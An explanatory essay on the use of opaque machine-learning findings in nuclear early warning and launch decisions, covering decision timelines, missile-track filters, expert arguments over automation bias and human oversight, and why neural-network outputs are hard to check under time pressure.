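# Opaque machine-learning findings in nuclear crises, and why people trust them under time pressure

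## How a missile warning becomes a decision, and where machine learning enters

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, sensors, computers and communication links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. Early warning is the part of NC3 that detects and assesses a possible missile attack. American NC3 has grown into more than 200 separate programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). The report records a one-day workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists held in Washington that February.

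These programmes have used computers for decades, mostly as decision-support systems, which analyse data or recommend action while a person makes the decision. Militaries are now adding machine-learning software, which learns its behaviour from data. The worry is that a leader with a few minutes to decide whether to fire may have to rely on a machine finding that nobody in the chain can check in time. A machine finding here means any statement about the world that machine-learning software produces, whether a detection, a classification, a probability or a written assessment.

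### From launch to order

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), by a former missile launch officer, gives a minute-by-minute schedule of the American process, using the example of a Russian attack with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Two headquarters do most of the early work: NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and STRATCOM, the command in charge of American nuclear forces.

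| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust plume and sends the data to NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon at once |
| 4 | Warning teams must give a first level of confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial advisers into a conference |
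| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses, and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; the teams confirm the attack and computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order and proves his or her identity with codes; the Pentagon war room transmits it |
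| 20–27 | Missile crews authenticate the order, and American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |

Warning officers look for agreement between satellites and radars, which work on different physical principles. Specialists call this practice dual phenomenology. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, lists the main sensors: two generations of infrared satellites, and long-range radars in Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom. The satellites detect heat, while the radars detect radio waves that bounce off a solid object. Sunlight on high cloud can fool a heat sensor, but it should not produce a matching radar track.

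On Blair's schedule, the radars, the second sensor, detect nothing until minute 10 at the earliest, by which time the STRATCOM commander has already briefed the president. The first confidence rating, the call to the president and the first briefing therefore all rest on the satellites and on what the officers already know about the state of the world. Chambers and colleagues note that attack assessment includes weighing the international situation to judge how likely a warning is to be false.

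The president, who alone has the authority to order a launch, may get less advice in the conference than its formal membership suggests. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes a call in which the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers give the president their assessment of the attack, while the STRATCOM commander explains the options. Blair writes that some of these people have failed to join in time, in both exercises and real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

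Published estimates of the time left for the decision run from two minutes to nearly half an hour, mostly because they include different steps. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) subtracts only the time the weapons themselves need (two minutes for ICBMs, twelve for submarine missiles), which leaves 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision together. An article in War on the Rocks allows five minutes for the launch sequence and leaves 25 for everything else. Blair estimates about seven minutes for the president's deliberation alone. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best.

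Blair's and Lewis's estimates may differ partly because they allow different safety margins. In Blair's timeline, the last ICBMs leave their silos at minute 27, just as the first Russian warheads could be landing, so any safety margin would shorten the president's seven minutes. On either estimate, the decision window (the time between a credible warning and the last moment a leader can act on it) is a few minutes in this scenario, and radar confirmation arrives somewhere in the middle of it.

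Missiles from submarines leave even less time, because a submarine can fire from much closer. Coastal radars provide the warning against them, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, a history of the Minuteman missile crews. Blair gives no separate schedule for such an attack, but in his timings American submarine missiles start launching at minute 35 to 40 and land at minute 50 to 60, which implies a flight of roughly 10 to 25 minutes. If Russian submarine missiles took 15 minutes and the warning staff worked at the pace in the table, the first briefing would end at minute 10. The first ICBM would leave its silo about five minutes after the president's order, so there would be no time to deliberate. Blair does not make this claim himself; it is calculated from his figures, and a real warning team might well move faster. He adds that stealthy cruise missiles fired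 from submarines off the coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

### Why there is a deadline at all

The deadline comes from the option to launch on warning, which means retaliating after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads arrive. Some American sources prefer the term "launch under attack". A Strategic Air Command history from 1968, included in the National Security Archive's (2019) collection, suggests that launching on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American ICBM sites. The option entered the official war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

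Chambers and colleagues explain that the pressure falls almost entirely on the ICBMs. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can take off if the warning comes early enough. A missile in a silo can neither hide nor move, so a president who wants to use it has to launch it before it is destroyed. They stress that the United States has kept the option to do this, but that several administrations have made it policy not to rely on it. If an attack threatened only a few silos, there would be little reason to hurry, since hundreds of other ICBMs and the submarines would survive. They argue that the pressure becomes severe only if Russia seems to be attempting a massive strike on American nuclear forces with a good chance of success, which they regard as extremely unlikely.

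They identify two other situations in which a president might want to act quickly: after an enemy has used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, and when an enemy seems about to fire weapons that American forces could destroy first. The first might allow hours or days, and the second anything from minutes upwards. They also describe officials going back and forth between working out what is happening and working out what to do, rather than moving straight from alarm to launch. In their account, a president can always decline to fire and keep gathering information. Machine findings can therefore matter well beyond the first minutes after a missile warning. A poor intelligence summary could mislead a president days into a crisis, just as a bad satellite track could minutes into an attack.

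Far less is public about Russia and China. NTI gives the ICBM flight time as under thirty minutes in both directions, so a Russian leader worried about missiles in silos would have about as little time to decide as an American one. In 1983, Soviet warning satellites falsely reported American launches, and a duty officer chose not to believe the report. The Federation's workshop heard from two academic specialists on China, and participants thought the structure of China's forces might give its military reasons to bring AI into NC3. They described a general move towards what Chinese writers call intelligent warfare, under increasingly centralised command, but acknowledged that little public information supports this description. They also observed that Washington and Beijing each assume the other is already pursuing nuclear uses of AI.

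### Written rules and learned behaviour

"AI" in this field covers two quite different kinds of software, and a good deal of confusion follows from that.

In older, rule-based software, engineers write out the conditions. A hypothetical rule might mark a heat source as a possible launch if it stays above a set brightness for ten seconds and moves along a path that a rocket could follow. Anyone with access to the code can read that rule, test it at its limits and find the line responsible when it gives a wrong result. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes existing missile warning systems as using rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory from the sensor data, then passing the result to human operators for validation.

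Machine learning starts from examples instead. Engineers gather past sensor tracks, label each one as a real missile or a false one, and run a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's scores separate the two groups. Nobody writes down the conditions for telling them apart, and in a deep neural network, which passes its data through many layers of such numbers, nobody can simply read those conditions off afterwards. Software of this kind can pick up combinations of speed, brightness and shape that no engineer would have thought to put into a rule. But it is also opaque, meaning that the people relying on it cannot tell why it gave a particular output. The Federation's background papers describe other weaknesses, including poor performance when real conditions differ from the training data (distribution shift) and vulnerability to small, deliberate changes in the input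 that a person would not notice.

Mishra and Reiner connect the preference for rules with determinism, the property of always giving the same output for the same input. That seems slightly off target, because a trained network whose weights no longer change can be deterministic too. For an officer on duty, the practical questions are whether anyone can explain why this track got this score, and whether the software will work properly in new situations, including a large nuclear attack, which no warning system has ever had to detect.

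### What the software might do, and what its user would see

The public record is clearest on the task of sorting real missiles from false ones. Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to an official Space Force article, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). A team there proposed a filter that would use dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false in real time. In a study of more than 100,000 past tracks, the team concluded that the filter could cut false missile tracks by 80 per cent without discarding a real event. Northrop Grumman, which builds the filter, gives a figure of 70 per cent on its *Ground Systems* page. Even an 80 per cent cut would leave operators with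 roughly 1,300 tracks a month.

Public accounts differ on what the operator would see. Sodders describes fewer false events reaching operators, which suggests that some tracks would never appear on the screen. John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman manager, told the trade publication C4ISRNET that the system would still show a doubtful track, marked as probably not a missile, and leave the decision to the operator. Under the first design, the operator could not correct the filter if it wrongly dropped a real missile. Under the second, the operator would have to decide how far to trust the label, and may come to accept it out of habit. Either design could lead to what psychologists call automation bias, which is relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants, by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag.

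In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) suggests two related uses. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and would presumably show the operator a match and a score. It could also search sensor readings for patterns that a failing instrument produces, and notify the operator that the alarm may come from a fault. This second use has an advantage over most others on the list because its output typically gives a person a reason to doubt an alarm.

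Detection itself comes before these steps and means picking a faint signal out of a noisy background. It produces only a mark on a screen showing that something is there. Better sensors do not remove the need for detection. Stengel's explanation for the filter was that more sensitive satellites produce more false tracks.

Fusion means combining data from many sensors into one picture. Mishra and Reiner give the example of Pathfinder, a system at NORAD that draws on more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors whose data used to be kept in separate systems. Its users see a common display, and NORAD says they assess threats faster with it. A single display is easier to read than a dozen feeds, but it can obscure how many independent sensors support a given track, which dual phenomenology requires an officer to know.

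The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms, is seeking a more ambitious version. Its notice, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, with bids due by 24 September 2026, calls for software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports, and displays the result within five seconds of the data arriving, or ideally two. Users would get alerts with confidence scores, the reasoning behind them, and a record of which data and tools produced the finding. DIU also wants the software to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". If no analyst could have found a pattern, it is not obvious how an analyst would judge the reasoning offered for it, especially within seconds. DIU wants the alerts to work with an analyst approving them, with a person only supervising, or with full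 automation. The notice covers space and missile threats in general and does not call for a nuclear command system.

Software could also look for preparations before a launch. Image-recognition programs can search satellite pictures for mobile launchers, and statistical models can use troop movements, deployments and supply lines to estimate the probability of an attack. The recipient might see a box drawn around a vehicle, or a percentage with a margin of error. To show how much presentation could matter, Jon Wolfsthal, who directs the Federation's Global Risk Program, contrasts a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one that reads "missile launch preparation detected", though both might come from the same satellite picture.

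Prediction has the strongest case for giving officials more time. Chambers and colleagues recommend better warning of an adversary's preparations because officials who start early can work out their options before any missile is launched. Participants in the Federation's workshop, however, counted predicting an adversary's behaviour among the risky uses, and some thought that rapid machine analysis might encourage leaders to decide faster and so use up the time it was supposed to create.

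Finally, a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, could summarise intelligence. The official would then receive a paragraph of ordinary prose, such as an account of the adversary's recent statements with a judgement about what they mean. Of all these outputs, it looks the most like a human analyst's work, and the reader may be unable to tell the difference unless someone labels it. Such models can produce false statements as fluently as true ones, and a briefing has no built-in check like the second sensor that may contradict a wrong radar track.

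### What is in use at the end of 2026

Official statements establish fairly little. In its 2025 statement to Congress, which Mishra and Reiner quote, STRATCOM promises to use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". It also mentions opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting them in the nuclear systems architecture, which implies that most of the adoption still lay ahead. It promises a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it is taken, for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The word "informing" covers steps far down the chain and, read strictly, might include a filter that selects which tracks an operator sees.

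It is unclear whether the filter is in service. The Space Force expected to accept it for operations by early 2025. Space Operations Command (2025) announced in September 2025 that the squadron which runs missile-warning satellites had accepted new data-processing software, but that software was delivered under a larger programme called FORGE, and the announcement does not establish whether the filter is in use. Agahi, writing in November 2026, still relied on reports from 2024 and wrote of what the filter could do "if successful". The DIU project is a request for bids, so it shows only what the Pentagon wants to acquire.

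Everything beyond that is inference by informed outsiders, who do not quite agree. The Federation's workshop concluded that the United States uses "classic", rule-based AI in several parts of its nuclear forces, such as combining early-warning data, and is likely exploring machine learning. It could not tell whether anyone was considering generative AI, which includes language models. Mishra and Reiner go further and write that language-processing tools are often applied in NC3 settings, though their primer identifies no fielded example. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, seems to contradict them all. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he writes that he sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into NC3.

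Much of this conflict is probably about definitions. If AI includes rule-based software, it has been in NC3 for decades. If it means modern learned systems inside the formal nuclear chain, Shanahan's statement is at least defensible, although it fits poorly with STRATCOM's own words about closing the gap. The most recent outside assessment is closer to his view. In an interview that War on the Rocks (2026) published in June, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though they mentioned some continuing work on NC3 cybersecurity. They said the department was focusing mainly on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had already used AI to support analysis and planning in operations against Iran. Old equipment also slows adoption. The Federation's participants thought that much of the American nuclear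 system was not modern enough to run current AI.

Shanahan's main point is that giving AI a secondary role in nuclear operations does not keep machine findings out of nuclear decisions. The Pentagon is adopting AI fastest in intelligence analysis, which feeds the briefings a president would hear in a crisis. A language model might help draft an assessment of an adversary's intentions for a routine purpose. That assessment could then be used in nuclear planning with no mention of the model, and the president and the STRATCOM commander would not know there was a machine finding to question. Shanahan wants a rule requiring analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Participants in the Federation's 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American guidance for deciding where in NC3 such software should be allowed.

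## Three views on machine findings in a nuclear crisis

Anyone who tried to write such guidance would have to settle a disagreement among specialists about the steps before a launch decision, where machine learning could help to detect, classify and interpret signs of an attack for the people who will decide. Almost nobody wants a machine to order the launch itself. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, dismisses the idea of giving ChatGPT the launch codes as a caricature, and notes that Presidents Biden and Xi jointly stressed human control over the decision to launch in November 2024.

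Some writers would keep opaque systems out of warning and nuclear decision support altogether. Others expect better analysis to give leaders more time and save them from mistakes. A third group would judge each use by whether a person can validate the output without rushing. Paul Scharre and Herbert Lin, two of the most active writers on the subject, have each made arguments for more than one of these views.

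### Keep opaque systems out

Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons policy, argued for exclusion in a 2025 debate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The proposal he opposed was a modest one. As Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* describes it, software would help to process intelligence on a possible strike, and people would still make every decision. His remarks, with some help from other writers, add up to an argument in five premises:

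1. A nuclear crisis would be unlike anything in the software's training data.
2. In a situation that new, the software may be wrong and still appear confident.
3. Nobody would have time to check the finding before a leader had to act on it.
4. People who had learned to trust the software would defer to it.
5. Nobody could undo the act that followed.

If all five hold, a human in the loop offers little protection, and the only reliable safeguard is to leave the software out.

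Scharre asked what training data anyone could have for nuclear war, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) likewise treats the gap between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to safe use. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study the State Department commissioned from the research organisation CNA, gives an example of how this gap could matter. Suppose a program has learned from peacetime data that a massive cyberattack may justify a nuclear response. In the middle of a major war, with thousands already dead, an adversary might choose a cyberattack because it is milder than another missile strike. The program could miss that and recommend escalation just as the adversary was trying to calm things down.

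This premise looks stronger for software that interprets intentions than for software that detects launches. A rocket plume obeys the same physics in peace and war, and the Space Force has more than 100,000 past tracks to learn from. But a large attack might look different from single test launches, with many plumes at once and an enemy trying to confuse the sensors.

Scharre's main worry about error is that a warning system could be accurate through years of peacetime and then fail badly in its first real crisis. He compared it to self-driving cars, which have driven well for long periods and then hit concrete barriers or parked fire trucks, despite having abundant real-world data to learn from. His further claim that AI cannot adapt to novelty is too sweeping, and newer systems may well cope better with unfamiliar problems. But he needs only the narrower claim that nobody can show in advance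 that a system will cope with a nuclear crisis, because nobody has one to test it on. Lin makes the related point that a user can recognise a bad output only by comparing it with some independent truth; in a missile attack, the last such test is whether the warheads arrive.

Anthony Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' workshop, he wrote that anyone was unlikely to be able to independently verify an AI system's conclusions while missiles were minutes away, especially now that more missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Lin describes the extreme case, a fully automated chain that begins with satellite and radar data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. Such a chain would technically satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop, but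 the leader would have no other information and so no basis for disagreeing with the recommendation. Peter Rautenbach argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2023 that a human in the loop is not enough to make AI safe in nuclear systems.

These writers agree most on the fourth premise, deference. Scharre thinks a good peacetime record would lull people into false confidence and they would stop paying attention. Aguirre doubts that officers would contradict a system that reported a launch. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, reports that Tong Zhao of Princeton University expects very short timelines to give military planners a stronger incentive to rely on AI. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, add a reason specific to language models, which they think imitate deliberation without being able to deliberate.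 A leader who mistakes the output for reasoned judgement has a motive to accept it beyond ordinary automation bias, and may find it convenient to shift some of the responsibility onto the machine.

Scharre accepts that people may tolerate some error in cars, or even in conventional airstrikes. But he thinks nuclear command requires zero tolerance for failure, because a nuclear strike cannot be undone, and that AI is nowhere near reliable enough for that.

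Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war even when its findings are correct. Paul Slovic is a psychologist known for his work on psychic numbing, the failure of human feeling to keep pace with the number of victims. He and Lin argue that a leader can know that a strike would kill a million people without grasping what that means. Urgent aims, such as saving troops or ending a war, also tend to crowd out remote consequences like ruined harvests and mass starvation. AI adds warnings, images and interpretations faster than anyone can digest them. In one of their scenarios, a system correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official reads the movement as possible preparation by the other side. More accurate software would not help here, because the problem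 is how the official interprets a true report. Slovic and Lin call for institutional guardrails that protect leaders from their worst impulses, which is a milder demand than exclusion.

The case for exclusion does not require every premise to be probable. If the possible result is nuclear war, even a small chance of passing through all five steps may be more than a government should accept. But the case also requires a premise missing from the list, that warning staff would do better without the software. No existing warning system is free of failures, and the Soviet false alarm of 1983 involved no machine learning. A defender of exclusion could reply that officers have had decades to learn the faults of the old systems, whereas a new system might reveal its worst faults only in a crisis. That reply is reasonable, but it is a claim about comparative reliability and needs evidence.

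Scharre has taken a softer line elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), written for War on the Rocks, he and Michael Depp accept that AI could reduce nuclear risk through better early warning and detection, if states implement it properly. He may object more to the systems and habits militaries have now than to any possible use of AI.

### Use better analysis to gain time and avoid human error

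Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staff member who has also worked for the defence company Anduril, took the other side in the debate with Scharre. She argued that because an intercontinental missile's flight time is so short, every minute staff spend working out what is happening leaves the president less time to make a judgement. If software can recognise patterns, classify objects or determine flight paths any faster, she said, the United States should use it. She also appealed to consistency, since the military already relies on AI to analyse satellite images and intercepted messages for other purposes.

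Scharre responds to the point about consistency by arguing that an error rate acceptable in one job may be unacceptable in another. Mineiro's point about time is harder to dismiss, and part of it does not depend on opaque software, since a conventional program can work out a flight path from measured positions. The dispute is about classification and interpretation, where nobody can write out the rules.

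McDonnell and colleagues describe four ways in which AI might give leaders more time:

- It might detect preparations earlier, by monitoring new construction, unusual vehicle movements around nuclear sites, or abnormal concentrations of key personnel.
- It might assess an attack in progress more quickly, then generate possible responses and compare their risks, feasibility and likely effect on the adversary.
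- It might speed up the validation and transmission of orders, and so shorten the gap between a leader's decision and the launch.
- It might help missiles, submarines and communication links to survive an attack, so that leaders would be less afraid of losing their forces by waiting.

Earlier warning and faster assessment help only if the leader believes the machine's finding. Quicker transmission and sturdier forces would give more time even to a president who distrusted every machine finding about the enemy, so Scharre's argument barely applies to them. The gain could be large relative to the time available. If software cut three minutes from the ten that Blair's schedule allows between the president's decision and the last ICBM launch, the president would have three more minutes to decide, which is the upper end of Lewis's estimate for the whole deliberation. But faster transmission has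 its own danger. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a faulty program that grants launch authority to the wrong person, linked to another that sends launch orders automatically, with little time for anyone to intervene.

Supporters of AI analysis also point out that people working without it have been slow and have given bad advice. At the start of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, analysts alerted senior officials at least 36 hours after a flight had photographed Soviet forces on the island. During the crisis, according to McDonnell and colleagues, most of President Kennedy's advisers recommended courses that would have led to nuclear war. The exceptions they name are Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, and, to a lesser extent, George Ball, an under secretary of state. A future president may have no such adviser. McDonnell and colleagues therefore suggest software that generates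 options for leaders and is trained to avoid escalation. Another program might warn that going ahead with a routine missile test, exercise or reconnaissance flight during a crisis would cross one of the adversary's red lines.

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, two scholars of international relations, make a related case for perspective-taking, or working out how events appear to the other side. They believe that a machine's unemotional analysis could help leaders understand an adversary and find more opportunities for restraint. For example, a president who regards a bomber flight as a precaution might benefit from a clear explanation of why the adversary could see it as the start of an attack.

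Researchers disagree about whether detachment is a virtue in nuclear decisions. Lin, in his 2025 article, gives wisdom, compassion and mercy a place in these decisions, and thinks that people who feel no real fear of nuclear war are probably the wrong ones to make them. Zhao suspects that AI models may not understand stakes as people do. But if Slovic and Lin are right about psychic numbing, human leaders often fail to feel the stakes too. Their argument supports the claim that unaided people misjudge, but it gives little reason to hope that more accurate information alone would correct this.

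Another problem with software that leans towards restraint is that it works only if leaders follow machine advice, which is the tendency Scharre fears. They may then also follow it when it is wrong. An advocate could answer that mistaken restraint usually does less harm than mistaken escalation. That seems right for a country whose submarines would survive an attack, but less obviously right for one whose whole arsenal is vulnerable.

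McDonnell and colleagues accept that crises are too rare to provide good training data, that habitual users may lose the skill of spotting faults, and that people can trust a system too much. They also worry about too little trust, since staff who disbelieve a correct picture of a battle can make poor choices. In one of their examples, the software works as intended, and a leader asks it whether there is evidence that an enemy nuclear attack is likely. The program counts any probability above 50 per cent as "likely" and answers yes, but the leader comes away believing that the probability is much higher than the program's own estimate. They write that in many cases states would have to overcome such problems before gaining the benefits, and that a poor attempt could increase the danger. They differ from Scharre mainly in treating these as problems that research, engineering and training can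 reduce.

### Judge each use by what it does

The Federation of American Scientists' workshop came closest to a general test. Presenters there were more concerned about outputs that support a rapid decision and that nobody can validate than about outputs that people can validate away from time pressure. A use can involve a rapid decision without being impossible to validate, or the reverse. Radar can confirm or contradict a missile track, for example, but perhaps too late. A forecast of what an adversary's leader intends may be impossible to confirm even in a week.

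Lin's longer list describes a lower-risk application as one that has minimal stakes, has commercial equivalents, allows time for human review, has clear evaluation criteria, can run in isolation if it fails, and has some way to limit the damage. The Space Force's filter for false missile tracks, which Lin does not discuss, meets only some of these conditions. Its developers can evaluate it against past tracks whose true nature they know, and radar offers some protection if it fails. But the stakes are as high as they could be, and there are a few minutes for review at best. Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out meets almost every condition, and airlines and factories have commercial reasons to want the same kind of software.

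The two sources rank the main uses as follows.

| Use | Federation of American Scientists' workshop | Lin |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when parts will fail | Low risk, with possible gains in safety | May well be helpful |
| Combining early-warning data | Low stakes, where the software is rule-based | Possibly helpful, but could give leaders false confidence |
| Preparing war plans | Higher risk; needs large amounts of data based on ground truth | Possibly helpful before a conflict, for instance in planning cruise missile routes |
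| Supporting decisions in a crisis | Higher risk | Benefits may or may not outweigh risks |
| Ordering a launch | Off limits | Absurd |

The workshop's participants and Lin differ on war plans, perhaps because they have different problems in mind. The participants worried that the data might be theoretical rather than real. Lin was thinking of planning before a conflict, when planners have time to examine the result.

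The workshop's low rating for early warning seems to conflict with its own test, since no other part of the process leaves people less time. Participants were apparently rating the rule-based software that does the job today. A learned classifier doing the same job would be much harder to defend by their criteria. Lin gives a reason for caution about any software in that role. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then reported an attack. He argues that a program using only sensor data would almost certainly have accepted the warning, because a realistic training tape contains the same data as a real attack. Rule-based software could have made the same mistake, so the example shows why someone in the chain needs evidence from outside the sensors, whether or not the software uses machine learning.

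Judging software by its function also means considering the forces it serves. Lin points out that a false warning is most dangerous to a country that may launch on warning, so the same software would pose less risk to one that had given up its silo-based missiles. The workshop's participants reasoned similarly that before adopting AI, governments should compare it with other ways of creating decision time, such as changes in doctrine or organisation and simpler technical upgrades. An earlier NTI paper also concludes that the merits of AI in nuclear systems depend on the application and the geopolitical setting. It adds that adoption appears inevitable, which would make excluding AI unachievable even if it were desirable.

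People who judge AI by its function can still disagree. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how conflicts escalate but opposes any reduction in the human role in launch decisions. The Federation's participants were warier of software that predicts what an adversary will do. They and Peters might agree if he means peacetime study, because analysts could then debate the results for months.

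Even that would not settle the matter, because findings can be reused. Some of the workshop's participants noted that conventional and nuclear forces share systems, so an analysis made for one purpose could end up serving another. Time pressure also depends on the situation rather than the software. An image-recognition tool may be harmless while analysts have time to check its results, but a year later the same tool may supply the only fact in a five-minute briefing. Any rule that sorts uses by function would therefore need a second rule about reuse. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation proposes first identifying the uses that nearly all informed observers consider unacceptable, then moving on to harder cases.

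### The questions of fact

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a government may accept to keep its silo-based missiles usable. Much of the rest depends on six questions that evidence could help answer.

1. Can a person check a machine finding in the minutes available? Scharre's side of the argument assumes not. Lin adds that machine learning on its own yields correlations and never causes, so it cannot explain why a conclusion is true. Mineiro's case needs either a check that is quick enough or software so reliable that the check hardly matters.

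2. How much should an alarm change a leader's mind when real attacks almost never happen? Scharre concentrates on catastrophic errors and Mineiro on lost minutes. What an alarm is worth also depends on how rare attacks are, and even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms if it is looking for something rare enough.

3. How readily do people defer to machine findings? Scharre, Aguirre, and Erskine and Miller expect a good deal of deference. Aguirre also grants that some people err in the other direction and ignore useful analysis. At the Federation's workshop, some participants guessed that national leaders, who tend to be older, would be slow to trust AI, and others said that leaders often accept it more easily than their subordinates do.

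4. Does faster analysis leave people more time to think, or does it speed up the whole crisis? McDonnell and colleagues list both as possibilities. If the United States, Russia and China all adopt AI in order to act sooner, they warn, each could leave the others with less time. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the National Security Council, and Chris McGuire, formerly of the State Department, take up the same question in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*.

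5. What do real alarms and mistakes show? Aguirre cites the Soviet officer who disbelieved his computer in 1983, while McDonnell and colleagues cite the advisers who nearly talked Kennedy into a war. More recent cases may bear more directly on machine learning, including the one behind Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*.

6. Can training, design and rules keep trust in proportion to reliability? McDonnell and colleagues are fairly hopeful, whereas the argument for exclusion assumes that such measures would fail under pressure. There is also a dispute about what kind of rule could work. Chatham House suggests extending the understanding between Biden and Xi to all nuclear-armed states. Lin regards international limits on AI in nuclear command as fundamentally unverifiable, since inspectors could not be sure what a given program does, and expects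 more from limits that states impose on themselves.

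## Whether a machine finding can be checked in the minutes available

A warning officer who doubts a machine finding can ask why the software produced it or check it against other evidence. Most research on opaque software deals with explaining outputs, but during a missile warning, the officer probably needs the other evidence more and has a better chance of getting it in time.

### Why nobody can read the reason off the network

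An image classifier far smaller than anything a military would use might take an infrared picture of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 brightness values, and give a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the picture is to show a missile plume. Between the picture and the score are 100 units, each with its own weight for every brightness value. Each unit multiplies the values by these weights, adds up the results along with one further number, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it is not. A final step multiplies the units' outputs by another set of weights, adds up the results along with one last number, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Training sets all 78,601 of the classifier's adjustable numbers.

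Suppose one picture scores 0.93 and an officer wants to know why. The officer could print out all the numbers, redo the arithmetic by hand and get 0.93 again, so in one sense nothing is hidden. But the individual numbers are hard to interpret. For example, a weight of −0.08 between pixel 300 and unit 17 had an effect only if unit 17 passed something on, which also depends on the other 783 pixels. The direction of that effect depends on another weight further along. Unit 17 has no label, and it may respond to a bright streak on the left or to a mixture of shapes that has no name. If the engineers retrained the classifier from a different random starting point, they would probably get similar accuracy from a completely different set of numbers.

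A complete answer to the officer's question therefore exists, but it is 78,601 numbers long. Large language models have billions of such numbers. The officer wants a short description, in terms a person can use, that would also predict the score for the next picture.

Software that learns from data is not necessarily opaque. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a small enough learned model can be transparent. By the same reasoning, a hand-written program with a million interacting rules might be too complex for anyone to understand, although a person would have written each rule with some meaning in mind.

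Scale and complexity are also only one source of opacity. In a 2016 article that Wood and Rebera draw on, Jenna Burrell distinguished them from secrecy and from the user's lack of technical training. Secrecy is common in this field. Wood, Robbins and colleagues note in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that militaries may classify or only partly publicise the design of their newest systems, so outsiders have to make educated guesses. Vendors' claims can also be hard to test. Clearview AI, which offered its facial-recognition software to Ukraine, claims to have collected two billion images from Russian social media, but Wood and colleagues find its overall reliability unclear.

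Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. A government can clear an officer to see classified test results, require access to a company's model by contract, and teach the officer what a score means. None of these remedies helps when the network is too large for even the engineers who built it to read. Wood and Rebera add that engineers may retrain a system every few weeks or months, perhaps faster than anyone can finish reviewing it. Opacity can also vary along the chain of command. A sensor operator may know that the classifier does badly at dawn, while the president may know only that "the system" has reported a launch.

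### Asking the software for its reasons

Researchers have several ways to produce shorter explanations. The main test of each is whether its explanations are faithful, meaning that they describe what actually produced the output, not just a plausible reason for it.

A saliency map is the usual tool for showing which parts of a picture most influenced its score. Software calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then colours the pixels with the largest effects. This takes little more computing than the classification itself, so the map can appear in well under a second. For the picture that scored 0.93, a map that coloured the plume would be mildly reassuring, while one that coloured a corner of the frame would be a good reason to suspect a faulty detector.

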